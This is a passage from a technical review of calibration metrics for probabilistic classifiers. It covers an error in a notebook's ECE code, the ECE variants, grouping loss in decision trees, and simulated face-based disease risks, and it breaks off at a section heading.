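Above 0.5 this does no harm. The prediction is correct exactly when the event happens, so the share of correct predictions equals the share of events. Below 0.5 the prediction is correct when the event does not happen. If a case has a true probability of 0.3 and a perfect score of 0.3, the prediction "no event" is correct 70% of the time. The code compares this 0.7 with the score of 0.3 and finds a gap of 0.4. For any perfect score $p$ below 0.5, the gap is

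$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p.$$

In the simulation, 46% of cases have a true probability below 0.5, and their gaps average 0.185. The ECE of perfect forecasts is therefore $0.46 \times 0.185 = 0.085$ before any noise. Binning does not lower this value, because the gaps are never negative and cannot cancel.

The notebook's remark could refer to either of two sources of randomness. One is the random draw of the outcomes. Its effect would fade as the sample grew, but this ECE would settle at 0.085 instead of zero. The other is the noise term $\varepsilon$ in the log-odds. The perfect scores already include $\varepsilon$ because it is part of the true probability, so it cannot make them wrong. But it affects this ECE indirectly by spreading out the true probabilities. Without it, nearly all of them would lie close to 0.51, and the average gap of $1-2p$ would shrink to less than 0.01.

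### The notebook's ten bins

The notebook prints its bins for the distortion $\alpha = 1/3$, which raises every score.

| Bin | Mean score | Share of events | Share of correct predictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.376 |
| 3 | 0.753 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 0.773 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.790 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.205 |
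| 6 | 0.808 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.313 |
| 7 | 0.823 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.288 |
| 8 | 0.840 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.210 |
| 9 | 0.862 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.218 |

Each bin holds 200 cases, so the ECE is the plain average of the gaps, 0.284. Every score in this sample exceeds 0.5, so the code always predicts the event and the two middle columns are identical. The notebook's ECE and the ordinary one agree, so the error doesn't show up in this example.

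The same table is enough to reconstruct the ECE of 0.110. The notebook uses the same random seed for the true probabilities, and the distortion keeps their order, so the ten bins contain the same cases and outcomes for the perfect and distorted forecasts. Cubing a bin's mean distorted score gives its mean true probability to within about 0.002.

| Bin | Mean true probability | Share of events | Share of correct predictions | Gap to correct predictions | Gap to events |
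|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.315 | 0.685 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.390 | 0.610 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.445 | 0.555 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.585 | about 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
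| 10 | 0.71 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Bin 5 contains scores on both sides of 0.5. The notebook does not print its share of correct predictions, so its gap here is the remainder after subtracting the other nine bins' contributions from the total ECE of 0.110.

The four lowest bins contribute 0.092 of the 0.110 ECE. Comparing the scores with the share of events instead gives an ECE of 0.036 for the same cases. That value is noise, because with 200 cases per bin, chance alone produces about 0.027 on average.

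### Why cautious scores look as good as perfect ones

This formula also assigns an ECE of 0.25 to the informed forecaster in the invented town, who gives the true chances of rain, 0.75 after a west wind and 0.25 after an east wind. The gap is 0 on westerly days. On easterly days the prediction "dry" is right 75% of the time, but the formula compares that with 0.25, so the gap is 0.50. The ECE is the average of the two gaps.

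A cautious forecaster who says 0.6 and 0.4 has gaps of 0.15 and 0.35, which also average 0.25. The exaggerating forecaster, who says 0.8 and 0.2, has gaps of 0.05 and 0.55, which average 0.30. So the formula penalizes exaggeration but gives the cautious forecaster the same ECE as a perfect one.

This holds generally when the cases are spread symmetrically around 0.5 and each score is on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability. Let $a$ be the distance of the true probability from 0.5, and $r$ the distance of the reported score from 0.5. Above 0.5 the prediction is correct with probability $0.5+a$ and the score is $0.5+r$, so the gap is $|a-r|$. Below 0.5 the prediction is again correct with probability $0.5+a$, but the score is $0.5-r$, so the gap is $a+r$. Half the cases lie on each side, and the average is

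$$\tfrac12|a-r| + \tfrac12(a+r) = \max(a, r).$$

The notebook's ECE is thus the average of the larger of the two distances, $a$ and $r$. If a model moves its scores towards 0.5, $r$ is smaller than $a$ and doesn't affect the ECE, so a model that reported only 0.501 and 0.499 could still get the same ECE as the perfect forecaster. If the model pushes its scores too far from 0.5, $r$ is larger than $a$ and the ECE rises.

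The simulated probabilities are not quite symmetric, since they average 0.512, so the squeezed scores do not tie exactly with the perfect ones. With unlimited data and ten bins, the two definitions give these values:

| Scores | Compared with events | Compared with correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0 | 0.085 |
| $\gamma = 1/3$ (squeezed towards 0.5) | 0.064 | 0.093 |
| $\gamma = 3$ (exaggerated) | 0.14 | 0.22 |
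| $\alpha = 1/3$ (too high) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| $\alpha = 3$ (too low) | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The right-hand column is still in the correct order, but only 0.008 separates the squeezed scores ($\gamma=1/3$) from the perfect ones. With the experiment's test sets of 800 cases, sampling noise reverses that order. Noise adds more to the ECE of the perfect forecasts because half of their bins have a true gap of zero, where noise can only increase the absolute gap. The expected ECE is then about 0.11 for the true probabilities and 0.10 for $\gamma=1/3$. The paper reports that every metric got worse under each distortion, but by this calculation this ECE improves on average for $\gamma=1/3$. The difference is smaller than the variation from one sample to the next.

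### Three legitimate versions of the ECE

The error is easy to make because two correct formulas look almost the same. According to *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024), Naeini and colleagues proposed the ECE in 2015 for yes/no events and compared scores with how often the event occurred. Guo and colleagues popularized a version for many classes in 2017. In that version, the event is that the model's top answer is right, and the forecast is the probability the model gave that answer.

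| Version | Forecast side | Observed side |
|---|---|---|
| Event ECE | Mean probability of the event | Share of events |
| Confidence ECE | Mean probability of the predicted class | Share of correct predictions |
| Class-by-class ECE | Mean probability of each class in turn | Share of cases in that class |
| The notebook's ECE | Mean probability of the event | Share of correct predictions |

The notebook takes its forecast from the first row and its observed value from the second. Taking both from the same row would be valid. A confidence ECE uses $1-p$ as the forecast when $p$ is below 0.5, which removes the extra gap of $1-2p$.

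The word "accuracy" adds to the confusion. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* uses it for the expected fraction of positives, which is the share of events. The calculation there is correct, but a programmer who read "accuracy" in its usual sense would write the notebook's code. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that with two classes, the ratio of positives replaces accuracy. The definition in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also uses the frequency of positive labels.

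With two classes, the event and class-by-class versions are equivalent, as *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) notes, because the probability of one class determines the other. The confidence version can still differ. Suppose that in another town it rains on 70% of westerly days and 10% of easterly days, both equally common, and a forecaster gives rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Every forecast is 0.1 too high, so the event ECE is 0.10. But the forecaster's confidence in the predicted outcome is always 0.8, and the predictions are right on 70% of westerly days and 90% of easterly days, or 80% overall. The confidence ECE is therefore 0, because the confidence version groups 0.8 forecasts of rain with 0.8 forecasts of dry weather, and their errors cancel.

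With three or more classes, all three versions can differ. In the 30-case example from Silva Filho and colleagues, the confidence ECE is 0.212, and the three classes have ECEs of 0.187, 0.147 and 0.202. The class-by-class ECE is the average of those three values, 0.179. Berta and colleagues' multi-class definition sums over the classes instead, which would give 0.536.

One bin accounts for 60% of the first class's ECE. It contains seven cases with a first-class probability of 0.7 or 0.8, but only two of them belong to that class, so the gap is 0.48. In the confidence version, the same seven cases share a bin with four others for which the model gave 0.7 or 0.8 to the third class, and three of those four are correct. The combined bin has 5 correct answers out of 11 and a gap of 0.30, which makes the model's overconfidence about the first class harder to see.

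A model can also be calibrated for each class separately but overconfident in its top predictions. Silva Filho and colleagues constructed 40 cases in which the predicted probabilities for every class match the observed frequencies exactly. The top probability is 0.4 in 20 of these cases, but the model is right in only 7 of those 20, or 35%.

### How much the choice changes the ranking

Jeremy Nixon and colleagues at Google measured the effect of such choices on image classifiers in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. One test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs of many kinds of objects. They recalibrated a model by histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. They did this once with all classes pooled and once separately for each class, then evaluated both results with the standard confidence ECE and with a version that computes the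 error for each class.

| ImageNet model | Confidence ECE | ECE by class |
|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Binning with classes pooled | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| Binning for each class | 0.083 | 0.156 |

Binning each class separately gave a worse confidence ECE than no recalibration, but the best ECE by class of the three methods. Each metric gave the better score to the method that resembled it. The values in the last column are larger partly because ImageNet's many classes leave few images per class, and noise inflates the gaps in sparse bins. The two metrics also disagreed on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Pooled binning had the lower confidence ECE (0.007 against 0.013), and separate binning had the lower ECE by class (0.019 against 0.021).

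In the comparison of eight recalibration methods under 32 metrics, six methods ranked first under at least one metric. Temperature scaling, which multiplies a model's log-probabilities by one constant and then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1, ranked first under the standard ECE. It ranked fifth when the only change was to use bins with equal counts instead of equal widths. The comparison covered one network and one dataset, CIFAR-10. Because the true probabilities were unknown, it cannot show which ranking was right.

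*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, found more agreement among metrics. It evaluated 117,702 trained networks, from 39,234 designs each trained on three image datasets. The ECE ranked the networks much as most other metrics did, including the Brier score and metrics without bins. Class-by-class versions of the ECE agreed less with the rest. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the class-by-class version with equal-count bins was even negatively correlated with the widely used metrics. The researchers suspect that equal-count bins give too much weight to the many tiny probabilities that a model assigns to unlikely classes.

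The two studies' results probably differ because they compared different things. Networks of very different designs, some good and some poor, can differ a lot in calibration, and most metrics detect a large difference. Eight recalibrated copies of a single network differ much less, so their ranking depends on the details of the metric. The larger study provides some support for this. Before temperature scaling, changing the number of bins had a fairly small effect on the ECE. After it, the networks' ECEs with 100 bins and with 500 bins were almost uncorrelated.

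### What remains of the case against the ECE

The corrected ECE, which is based on the share of events, ranks the distortions correctly. A confidence ECE would give practically the same values here, because the errors at $\gamma = 1/3$ and $\gamma = 3$ are symmetric around 0.5 and the $\alpha$ distortions put nearly all scores on one side of 0.5. In test sets of 800 cases, the expected value of the corrected ECE is about 0.04 for the true probabilities and 0.08 for $\gamma = 1/3$, so it also ranks these two correctly on average.

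Part of the team's objection therefore stands, since even the corrected ECE of perfect forecasts is about 0.04 rather than zero. Their own LCS isn't zero for perfect forecasts either. It is about 0.002, but it averages squared gaps, so the comparable figure is its square root, which is also about 0.04.

The binning doesn't explain the error either. The notebook also computes a metric called QMSE, the average squared gap between mean score and share of events in the same ten bins, but omits it from the comparison plots. Calculated from the first table of bins, the QMSE at $\alpha = 1/3$ is 0.086, close to the true squared error of 0.083. For the true probabilities, it is about 0.0017, close to the correct value of 0.

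The original conclusion affected the rest of the paper. Fernandes Machado and colleagues cited the poor performance of the ECE and the Brier score in the simulation when they tested random forests on credit-card defaults in Taiwan. They made the LCS the only calibration metric in the main results and moved the others to an appendix. The simulation was their only evidence for that choice, because the true default probabilities of those 30,000 customers are unknown.

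## Decision trees: well-calibrated forecasts that are far from the truth

The distortions with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ produced no grouping loss, but a later experiment by the same group produced a lot. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, fitted decision trees of many sizes to simulated data and checked which metric selected the tree closest to the true probabilities.

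### One tree for each metric

A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves and gives every case in a leaf the same score. A tree with five leaves can therefore give at most five different scores, even if it forecasts 10,000 cases whose true probabilities all differ.

In the main simulation, each case has two features drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the log-odds of the event are $0.5x_1 + x_2$. The true probabilities average 0.5. Numerical integration puts their standard deviation at 0.225 and the irreducible term of the Brier score at 0.199.

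The researchers controlled tree size by setting the minimum number of training cases per leaf, from 2 to 1,024. They drew 10,000 cases each for training, validation and testing. For each metric, they picked the tree with the best value on the validation cases, then calculated all the metrics for that tree on the test cases. They repeated this 100 times, and the table shows the averages.

| Tree | Leaves | True squared error | Brier score | Brier minus true squared error | ICI |
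|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5 | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.200 | 0.012 |
| Lowest ICI | 10 | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.200 | 0.012 |
| Lowest true squared error | 30 | 0.003 | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.014 |
| Lowest Brier score | 31 | 0.004 | 0.203 | 0.199 | 0.014 |
| Highest AUC | 33 | 0.004 | 0.203 | 0.199 | 0.015 |
| Largest | 1,999 | 0.134 | 0.333 | 0.199 | 0.289 |

In every row, the Brier score exceeds the true squared error by 0.199 or 0.200, which is the irreducible term. It therefore ranks the trees in the same order as the true squared error, apart from ties in the third decimal. Choosing by the Brier score, which needs only outcomes, produced trees about as large and accurate as choosing by the true squared error, which needs the true probabilities. The paper's other simulations, which use different features and formulas, give the same result with constants of about 0.117, 0.218 and 0.200.

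AUC, which did not change under the $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ distortions, also did well here. The trees differ mainly in how finely they separate cases, and AUC measures separation.

The trees rank differently on the ICI, the average absolute gap between the scores and a smooth calibration curve. The smallest tree and the tree chosen by ICI both have the lowest ICI, 0.012, but their true squared errors are between two and four times that of the best tree.

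### Why five leaves look well calibrated

The five-leaf tree has about 2,000 training cases per leaf. Each leaf's score is the share of events among its cases, which is usually within about 0.01 of the leaf's average true probability, so the squared calibration error is only about 0.0001. Practically all of the tree's true squared error of 0.012 is grouping loss. The true probabilities inside a leaf typically differ from the score by about 0.11, the square root of 0.012.

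More leaves reduce the grouping loss, because each leaf covers a narrower range of true probabilities. But each leaf also gets fewer training cases, so its score becomes a less reliable estimate and calibration error grows. The true squared error is the sum of the two and is lowest at about 30 leaves. The ICI measures only calibration error, and on average it rose with the number of leaves.

For a tree with five leaves, chance differences between the event frequencies in 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases are enough to give an ICI of roughly 0.01, so the 0.012 in the table is nearly all noise. The ICIs of the five trees with 5 to 33 leaves differ by at most 0.003, less than the standard deviation of 0.004 or more between replications. Unsurprisingly, the trees chosen by ICI varied widely in size, with an average of 10 leaves and a standard deviation of 7.

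The researchers left out the tree with no splits. Its ICI would be below 0.01, better than any tree in the table, but its true squared error would be 0.051, the variance of the true probabilities.

The largest tree is the worst by both the ICI and the true squared error. It averages five training cases per leaf, and its splits fit noise in the training sample. Most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, although few of the true probabilities are. Grouping loss cannot exceed the variance of the true probabilities, 0.051, so at least 0.083 of the tree's squared error of 0.134 must be calibration error, which is large enough for a calibration metric to detect easily.

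A tree with many leaves can still have few distinct scores. Shaker and Hüllermeier point out that two leaves with the same share of events form a single group for calibration, even if they cover quite different cases. Leaves with two to five training cases can have only eleven different shares of events, so hundreds of the largest tree's leaves must have the same score as another leaf.

Smaller single trees look better calibrated, but this rule does not hold for random forests. A forest averages the scores of its trees, and that average need not match the event frequency among the cases that receive it. When Fernandes Machado and colleagues added 100 irrelevant features to the main simulation, the random forest with the highest AUC had an ICI of 0.07 because its scores were too close together. Shaker and Hüllermeier trained forests with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 8 on simulated data and got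 the best calibration at a depth of 4.

### A second test against known probabilities

Shaker and Hüllermeier also compared the ECE directly with the true squared error. They drew two classes from two bell-shaped distributions, so they could compute the true probability at every point, and moved the distributions apart in steps. They used 2, 5, 10 and 20 features, with 1,000 cases each time, and averaged the results over five runs.

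With more features, the true squared error rose at intermediate degrees of overlap, where the ECE tended to be lowest. Grouping loss would explain this, since a forest trained on 1,000 cases in 20 dimensions can easily give similar scores to cases with different true probabilities. Shaker and Hüllermeier did not measure grouping loss. They also note that they did not have the true calibration error, so they could not check how accurately the ECE estimated it. They could have approximated it by drawing many more test cases from the same clouds.

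The Brier score would not track the true squared error across this experiment either, because it includes an irreducible term that shrinks as the clouds move apart. It ranks the methods correctly only when they are compared at the same degree of overlap.

### Choosing the tree whose scores have the right distribution

Fernandes Machado and colleagues draw a different lesson from their trees. They recommend choosing the model whose scores are distributed most like the true probabilities. To measure this, they divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 intervals and calculate the share of scores $a_i$ and the share of true probabilities $b_i$ in each interval. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical:

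$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} a_i \log\frac{a_i}{b_i}.$$

The five-leaf tree has a high divergence, 1.81, because its five scores can fill at most five of the 20 intervals. The lowest divergence is 0.09, from a tree with 97 leaves on average.

Their reason is that calibration metrics evaluate a model only at the scores it gives. A model that gives a few middling scores can appear well calibrated even if many people are at very high or very low risk. Their example is car accidents, where it matters whether drivers' risks are all near 10% or range from 5% to 40%. An insurer that wanted to know how many customers have a risk above 30% would get a poor answer from a tree with five scores. The loss in AUC was small, 0.741 against 0.750 for the tree chosen by AUC.

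But the tree chosen by KL divergence has a true squared error of 0.008, twice that of the tree chosen by the Brier score, and its ICI is also twice as high, at 0.029. The divergence compares two histograms, which do not record which case received which score. In the invented town, a forecaster who mixed up the winds, saying 0.25 after a west wind and 0.75 after an east wind, would have the right distribution of scores and a divergence of zero, even though every forecast would be wrong by 0.5.

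The paper justifies the KL divergence partly by its role in the logarithmic loss, where it measures the distance between the score and the true probability for each case and is then averaged over the cases. The 20-interval version is also called KL divergence, but it is a different quantity because it compares the pooled scores with the pooled true probabilities.

A little algebra shows how much the matching can cost. Suppose that the scores have the same mean and the same variance $V$ as the true probabilities, and that the correlation between the two is $\rho$. The true squared error is then

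$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Q)^2] = V + V - 2\rho V = 2V(1-\rho).$$

If the forecaster instead multiplied every score's distance from the mean by $\rho$, the error would fall to $V(1-\rho^2)$. The scores with the matching spread have an error $2/(1+\rho)$ times as large. This factor is about 1 for a nearly perfect model ($\rho$ close to 1) and approaches 2 for a weak one ($\rho$ close to 0).

The paper's other simulations show this pattern. The table gives true squared errors.

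| Simulation | Smallest tree | Lowest Brier score | Lowest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Two features, probabilities cubed | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Ten features | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Three features, curved effects | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.055 |

In the last two rows, the KL choice is further from the truth than even the smallest tree. This is because the code in *Decision Trees*, a chapter of the paper's online notebook, fits every tree to $x_1$ and $x_2$ only, although the paper says the trees could use all the features. The published results are consistent with the code, since the largest tree still averages exactly 1,999 leaves after 100 irrelevant features are added. In the ten-feature simulation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ account for less than a tenth of the variance of the log-odds, so no tree could tell the cases apart well, and only overfitted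 trees had widely spread scores. The KL criterion selected trees with 253 leaves on average, whose scores had almost exactly the right spread but an ICI of 0.129 and an AUC of 0.516, hardly better than guessing.

This accident makes the simulation more realistic, since most real models lack some of the information that determines the true probabilities. The paper says that a well-calibrated model's scores have the same distribution as the true probabilities, but this is true only when there is no grouping loss. The variance of the true probabilities equals the variance of the calibration curve plus the grouping loss, so a calibrated model that lacks some of this information must have scores that vary less than the true probabilities.

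The same fact explains a result in the group's follow-up paper, *Post-Calibration Techniques* (2024). Machado, Charpentier and colleagues found that recalibration with an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or a rising step function (isotonic regression) can improve calibration while moving the distribution of scores further from that of the true probabilities. Good recalibration should have both effects when a model has too little information.

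In the main simulation, the KL criterion did little harm to random forests or to XGBoost, a program that adds up many small trees. These models used all the features, and their Brier scores stayed the same to two decimal places.

On real data the true distribution is unknown, so Fernandes Machado and colleagues replaced it with a smooth curve fitted to the scores of a simpler statistical model. They tested this on ten public datasets with a random forest and XGBoost. Choosing models by KL divergence from the curve instead of by AUC raised the Brier score in 14 of the 20 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.04, and lowered it in none. The models chosen each way forecast the same test cases, so these differences estimate how much further the KL-chosen models were from the true probabilities. In one dataset, the task is to predict whether mushrooms are edible, which the features determine almost perfectly.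 The Brier score there rose by 0.02, probably because the simpler model's scores were too cautious to be a good target.

### Estimating grouping loss without the true probabilities

Calibration metrics don't measure the grouping loss, but researchers can estimate part of it from outcomes. The first table gives a rough estimate for the five-leaf tree. Splitting it further, to about 30 leaves, lowered the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.203. That drop of 0.009 must come from the grouping loss, because the five-leaf tree's calibration error was already close to zero.

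In 2022 Perez-Lebel and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for any model:

1. Sort the cases into about 15 bins by score.
2. In each bin, use half of the cases to fit a small decision tree that predicts the outcome from the features. Its leaves divide the bin into regions.
3. Use the other half to calculate the event frequency in each region.
4. Calculate the variance of these frequencies around the frequency of the whole bin, and average it over the bins.

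If a bin with an event frequency of 0.7 splits into two equal regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance is 0.01. The raw result is too high for two reasons. Frequencies in small regions vary by chance, which with 30 cases per region can add up to about 0.007 here. Cases in the same bin also have slightly different scores, so some of the variation between regions comes from the calibration curve. The method subtracts an estimate of each effect. The result is a lower bound, because it leaves out differences between cases in the same region.

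The researchers tested the method on simulated data with a calibrated model and a known grouping loss. With enough regions, the estimate came close to the true value from below, while the uncorrected variance was far too high. They then tested 15 image classifiers on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of objects. Most of the classifiers showed substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. After recalibration, one network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of images and underconfident on others. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on and no sign of it on the others.

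*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) examines how much grouping loss worsens decisions based on the scores. Suppose a platform removes a post if its probability of being hate speech exceeds a threshold set by how harmful each kind of mistake is. A group of posts has a recalibrated probability of 0.5, but half have a true probability of 0.4 and half 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform treats both halves alike and makes the wrong choice for one. If the losses from the two kinds of mistake add up to 1, this adds an average loss of 0.05 per post. With a threshold of 0.2, the same grouping loss would do no harm, since both halves are above it.

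The researchers proved bounds that hold for any distribution. When the recalibrated probability equals the threshold, a grouping loss of $G$ causes a loss of at least $G$ and at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{G}$. In the example, $G$ is 0.01, so the loss of 0.05 is the largest possible.

The estimates were tested on six pretrained language models, 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Each model was first recalibrated, then improved further with methods that also use the text, such as retraining its last layer. The estimated harm from grouping loss explained about half of the variation in the gain from this second step ($r^2 \approx 0.5$), while the ECE, the Brier score and AUC each explained a tenth or less.

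The comparison favours the new estimate, though, because that estimate takes the threshold into account. A model's ECE, Brier score and AUC on a dataset are the same for all 11 thresholds, so they cannot explain why the gain differs from one threshold to another. The Brier score was also at a disadvantage because it includes the irreducible term, which varies between datasets.

The researchers also used the regions to correct the scores, replacing each score with the event frequency in its bin and region. This takes almost no extra computation once the grouping loss has been estimated, but it gave smaller gains than retraining the last layer or fitting a new model on top of the old one. The slowest of those alternatives, a set of boosted trees, took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

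## Neural networks that predict disease risk from faces

In *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) compared metrics with known probabilities for neural networks that read photographs. They used UTKFace, a public collection of faces with recorded ages, and invented a disease whose risk depends only on age. They then randomly labelled each person ill or healthy according to that risk. They trained the networks on 16,641 photographs and outcomes, without the ages or risks, tuned them on another 4,738 photographs, and compared their forecasts with the true risks on the remaining 2,329.

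The researchers repeated this with five risk functions.

| Scenario | Risk at age 20 | Risk at age 40 | Risk at age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Centered | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Skewed | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Discrete | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Linear imitates weather forecasting, Centered imitates cancer survival, and Skewed imitates car collisions, which are rare.

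The researchers compared eleven methods. The simplest was a network trained to minimize the logarithmic loss until its loss on the tuning photographs stopped improving. Three methods recalibrate this plain network (temperature scaling, Platt scaling and Dirichlet calibration), and a fourth, Mix-n-Match, combines several recalibrated versions of it. A deep ensemble averages five separately trained networks. Three methods change the training itself by using focal loss, a penalty on very confident forecasts, or MMCE, a penalty on miscalibration. The remaining two are versions of the researchers' own method, Calibrated Probability Estimation (CaPE), which alternates between fitting the outcomes and fitting the event frequencies among cases with similar scores.

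A twelfth network served as a reference. It received a newly drawn outcome for each face in every round of training, so it could learn the risks instead of memorizing one set of outcomes.

### Maximum calibration error and Kolmogorov–Smirnov error

Besides the Brier score, the ECE and AUC, the comparison included two metrics that measure the largest error instead of the average. The maximum calibration error (MCE), the binned counterpart of Emax, is the widest gap between mean score and event frequency in any of the bins used for the ECE. In the 100-day rain record with gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the ECE is 0.10 and the MCE is 0.15.

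The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error needs no bins. Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, adapted it from a statistical test that compares two distributions. It sorts the cases by score, keeps a running total of score minus outcome, and reports the total's greatest distance from zero, divided by the number of cases:

$$\text{KS} = \max_{\sigma}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,S_i\le\sigma}(S_i-Y_i)\right|.$$

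The running total is 0.02, 0 and 0.06 at the ends of the three bins in the rain record, so the KS error measured at those points is 0.06. The forecasts in the middle bin are too low, which cancels the excess from the bottom bin.

Gupta and colleagues show that the KS error equals the L1 calibration error when the scores are too high everywhere or too low everywhere, because no errors cancel. The KS error is much smaller than the L1 error for an overconfident model, whose scores are too low below 0.5 and too high above it. For the simulated scores with log-odds multiplied by three, the KS error would be about 0.06 with unlimited data, while the L1 error is 0.139.

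### How well each metric followed the true squared error

Liu and colleagues conclude from scatter plots that the Brier score is highly correlated with the true squared error, unlike the ECE, the MCE, the KS error and AUC. They print no correlation coefficients, but their appendix lists four of the metrics and the true squared error for all 12 networks, which is enough to calculate rank correlations. A rank correlation of 1 means that the metric puts the 12 networks in the same order as the true squared error does.

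| Scenario | Brier score | ECE | MCE | KS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Centered | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Skewed | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Discrete | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The Brier score did best, or tied for best, in every scenario. But the calibration metrics did better than the paper's wording suggests, since all their correlations are at least 0.5. Each coefficient was computed from only 12 networks, five of which are the plain network and its recalibrated versions, so small differences between coefficients mean little.

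The Brier score's correlation fell when the networks' true squared errors were too close to tell apart with 2,329 test cases. In expectation, the Brier score minus the true squared error is the same for all networks in a scenario. In the Linear scenario, this difference varied by chance between 0.176 and 0.180, while the true squared errors ranged from 0.011 to 0.042, so chance barely affected the networks' ranking. In the Centered scenario, the difference varied between 0.240 and 0.243, about as much as the true squared errors, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.005.

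In the Centered scenario, even a forecaster who gave everyone the average risk would have a true squared error of only about 0.005. This estimate relies on the irreducible terms of the Linear and Skewed scenarios, which imply that the people in the test photographs were about 33 years old on average, with a standard deviation of about 21 years. Four of the eleven methods had an error of 0.0048, so they had learned practically nothing useful from the faces.

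The correlations also don't show how much an evaluator would lose by using the wrong metric to choose a method. For each metric, the next table shows the true squared error of the method that scored best on it, excluding the reference network.

| Scenario | Best available | Lowest Brier score | Lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0174 | 0.0178 | 0.0190 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0516 | 0.0517 | 0.0578 |
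| Centered | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0041 |
| Skewed | 0.0039 | 0.0040 | 0.0055 |
| Discrete | 0.0181 | 0.0209 | 0.0209 |

Selecting by Brier score gave the best method, or one very close to it, in four scenarios. In the Discrete scenario, MMCE ranked first on both metrics but fifth by true squared error.

Liu and colleagues had an interest in the result, because their method, CaPE, does well on the Brier score. But the conclusion holds without CaPE. When its two versions are excluded, the Brier score's correlations are 0.99, 0.98, 0.70, 0.86 and 0.83, in the order of the table. The ECE then does better only in the Centered scenario, at 0.83. The decomposition of the Brier score also guarantees the correct order on average, regardless of who proposes the method.

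### Why networks with the same ECE differ

The distorted scores in the experiment with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ had only calibration error. Trained networks also have grouping loss. A network has to judge age from a photograph, so it will give the same score to some 35-year-olds and some 50-year-olds whose true risks differ.

In the Linear scenario, Platt scaling and the deep ensemble had nearly identical ECEs, 0.0429 and 0.0426, but their true squared errors were 0.0248 and 0.0190. A typical calibration gap of 0.04 adds only about 0.002 to the squared error, so most of the difference must be grouping loss. The ensemble was better at distinguishing faces with different risks, and it had a lower Brier score (0.199 against 0.202).

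In this scenario, the plain network had both calibration error and grouping loss. Its ECE (0.123) and KS error (0.122) were almost equal, which means that nearly all its scores erred in the same direction. Platt scaling corrected much of this bias, reducing the true squared error from 0.042 to 0.025, but like any recalibration, it could not reduce the grouping loss.

AUC does not measure calibration. Temperature and Platt scaling keep the order of the scores, so AUC stayed the same although the true squared error changed by 40%.

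Even the reference network in the Linear scenario had a true squared error of 0.011, equivalent to misjudging a person's age by about 11 years. Some of this error is unavoidable, because people of the same age can look older or younger. The errors were largest in the Sigmoid scenario, where the risk climbs from 0.10 to 0.94 between the ages of 20 and 40, so a small error in age causes a large error in risk. The reference network had the third-smallest true squared error there, 0.053, but the third-highest ECE, 0.064. An evaluator who relied on the ECE would have chosen focal loss over it, because focal loss had an ECE of 0.047, but its true squared error was larger, at 0.069.

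Liu and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration and refinement. Refinement is the average of $C(1-C)$, where $C$ is the event frequency among cases with the same score. It equals the grouping loss plus the irreducible term. Large refinement can therefore mean either that the network separates cases poorly or that the events are hard to predict, and we cannot tell which from real data.

### The same methods on three real datasets

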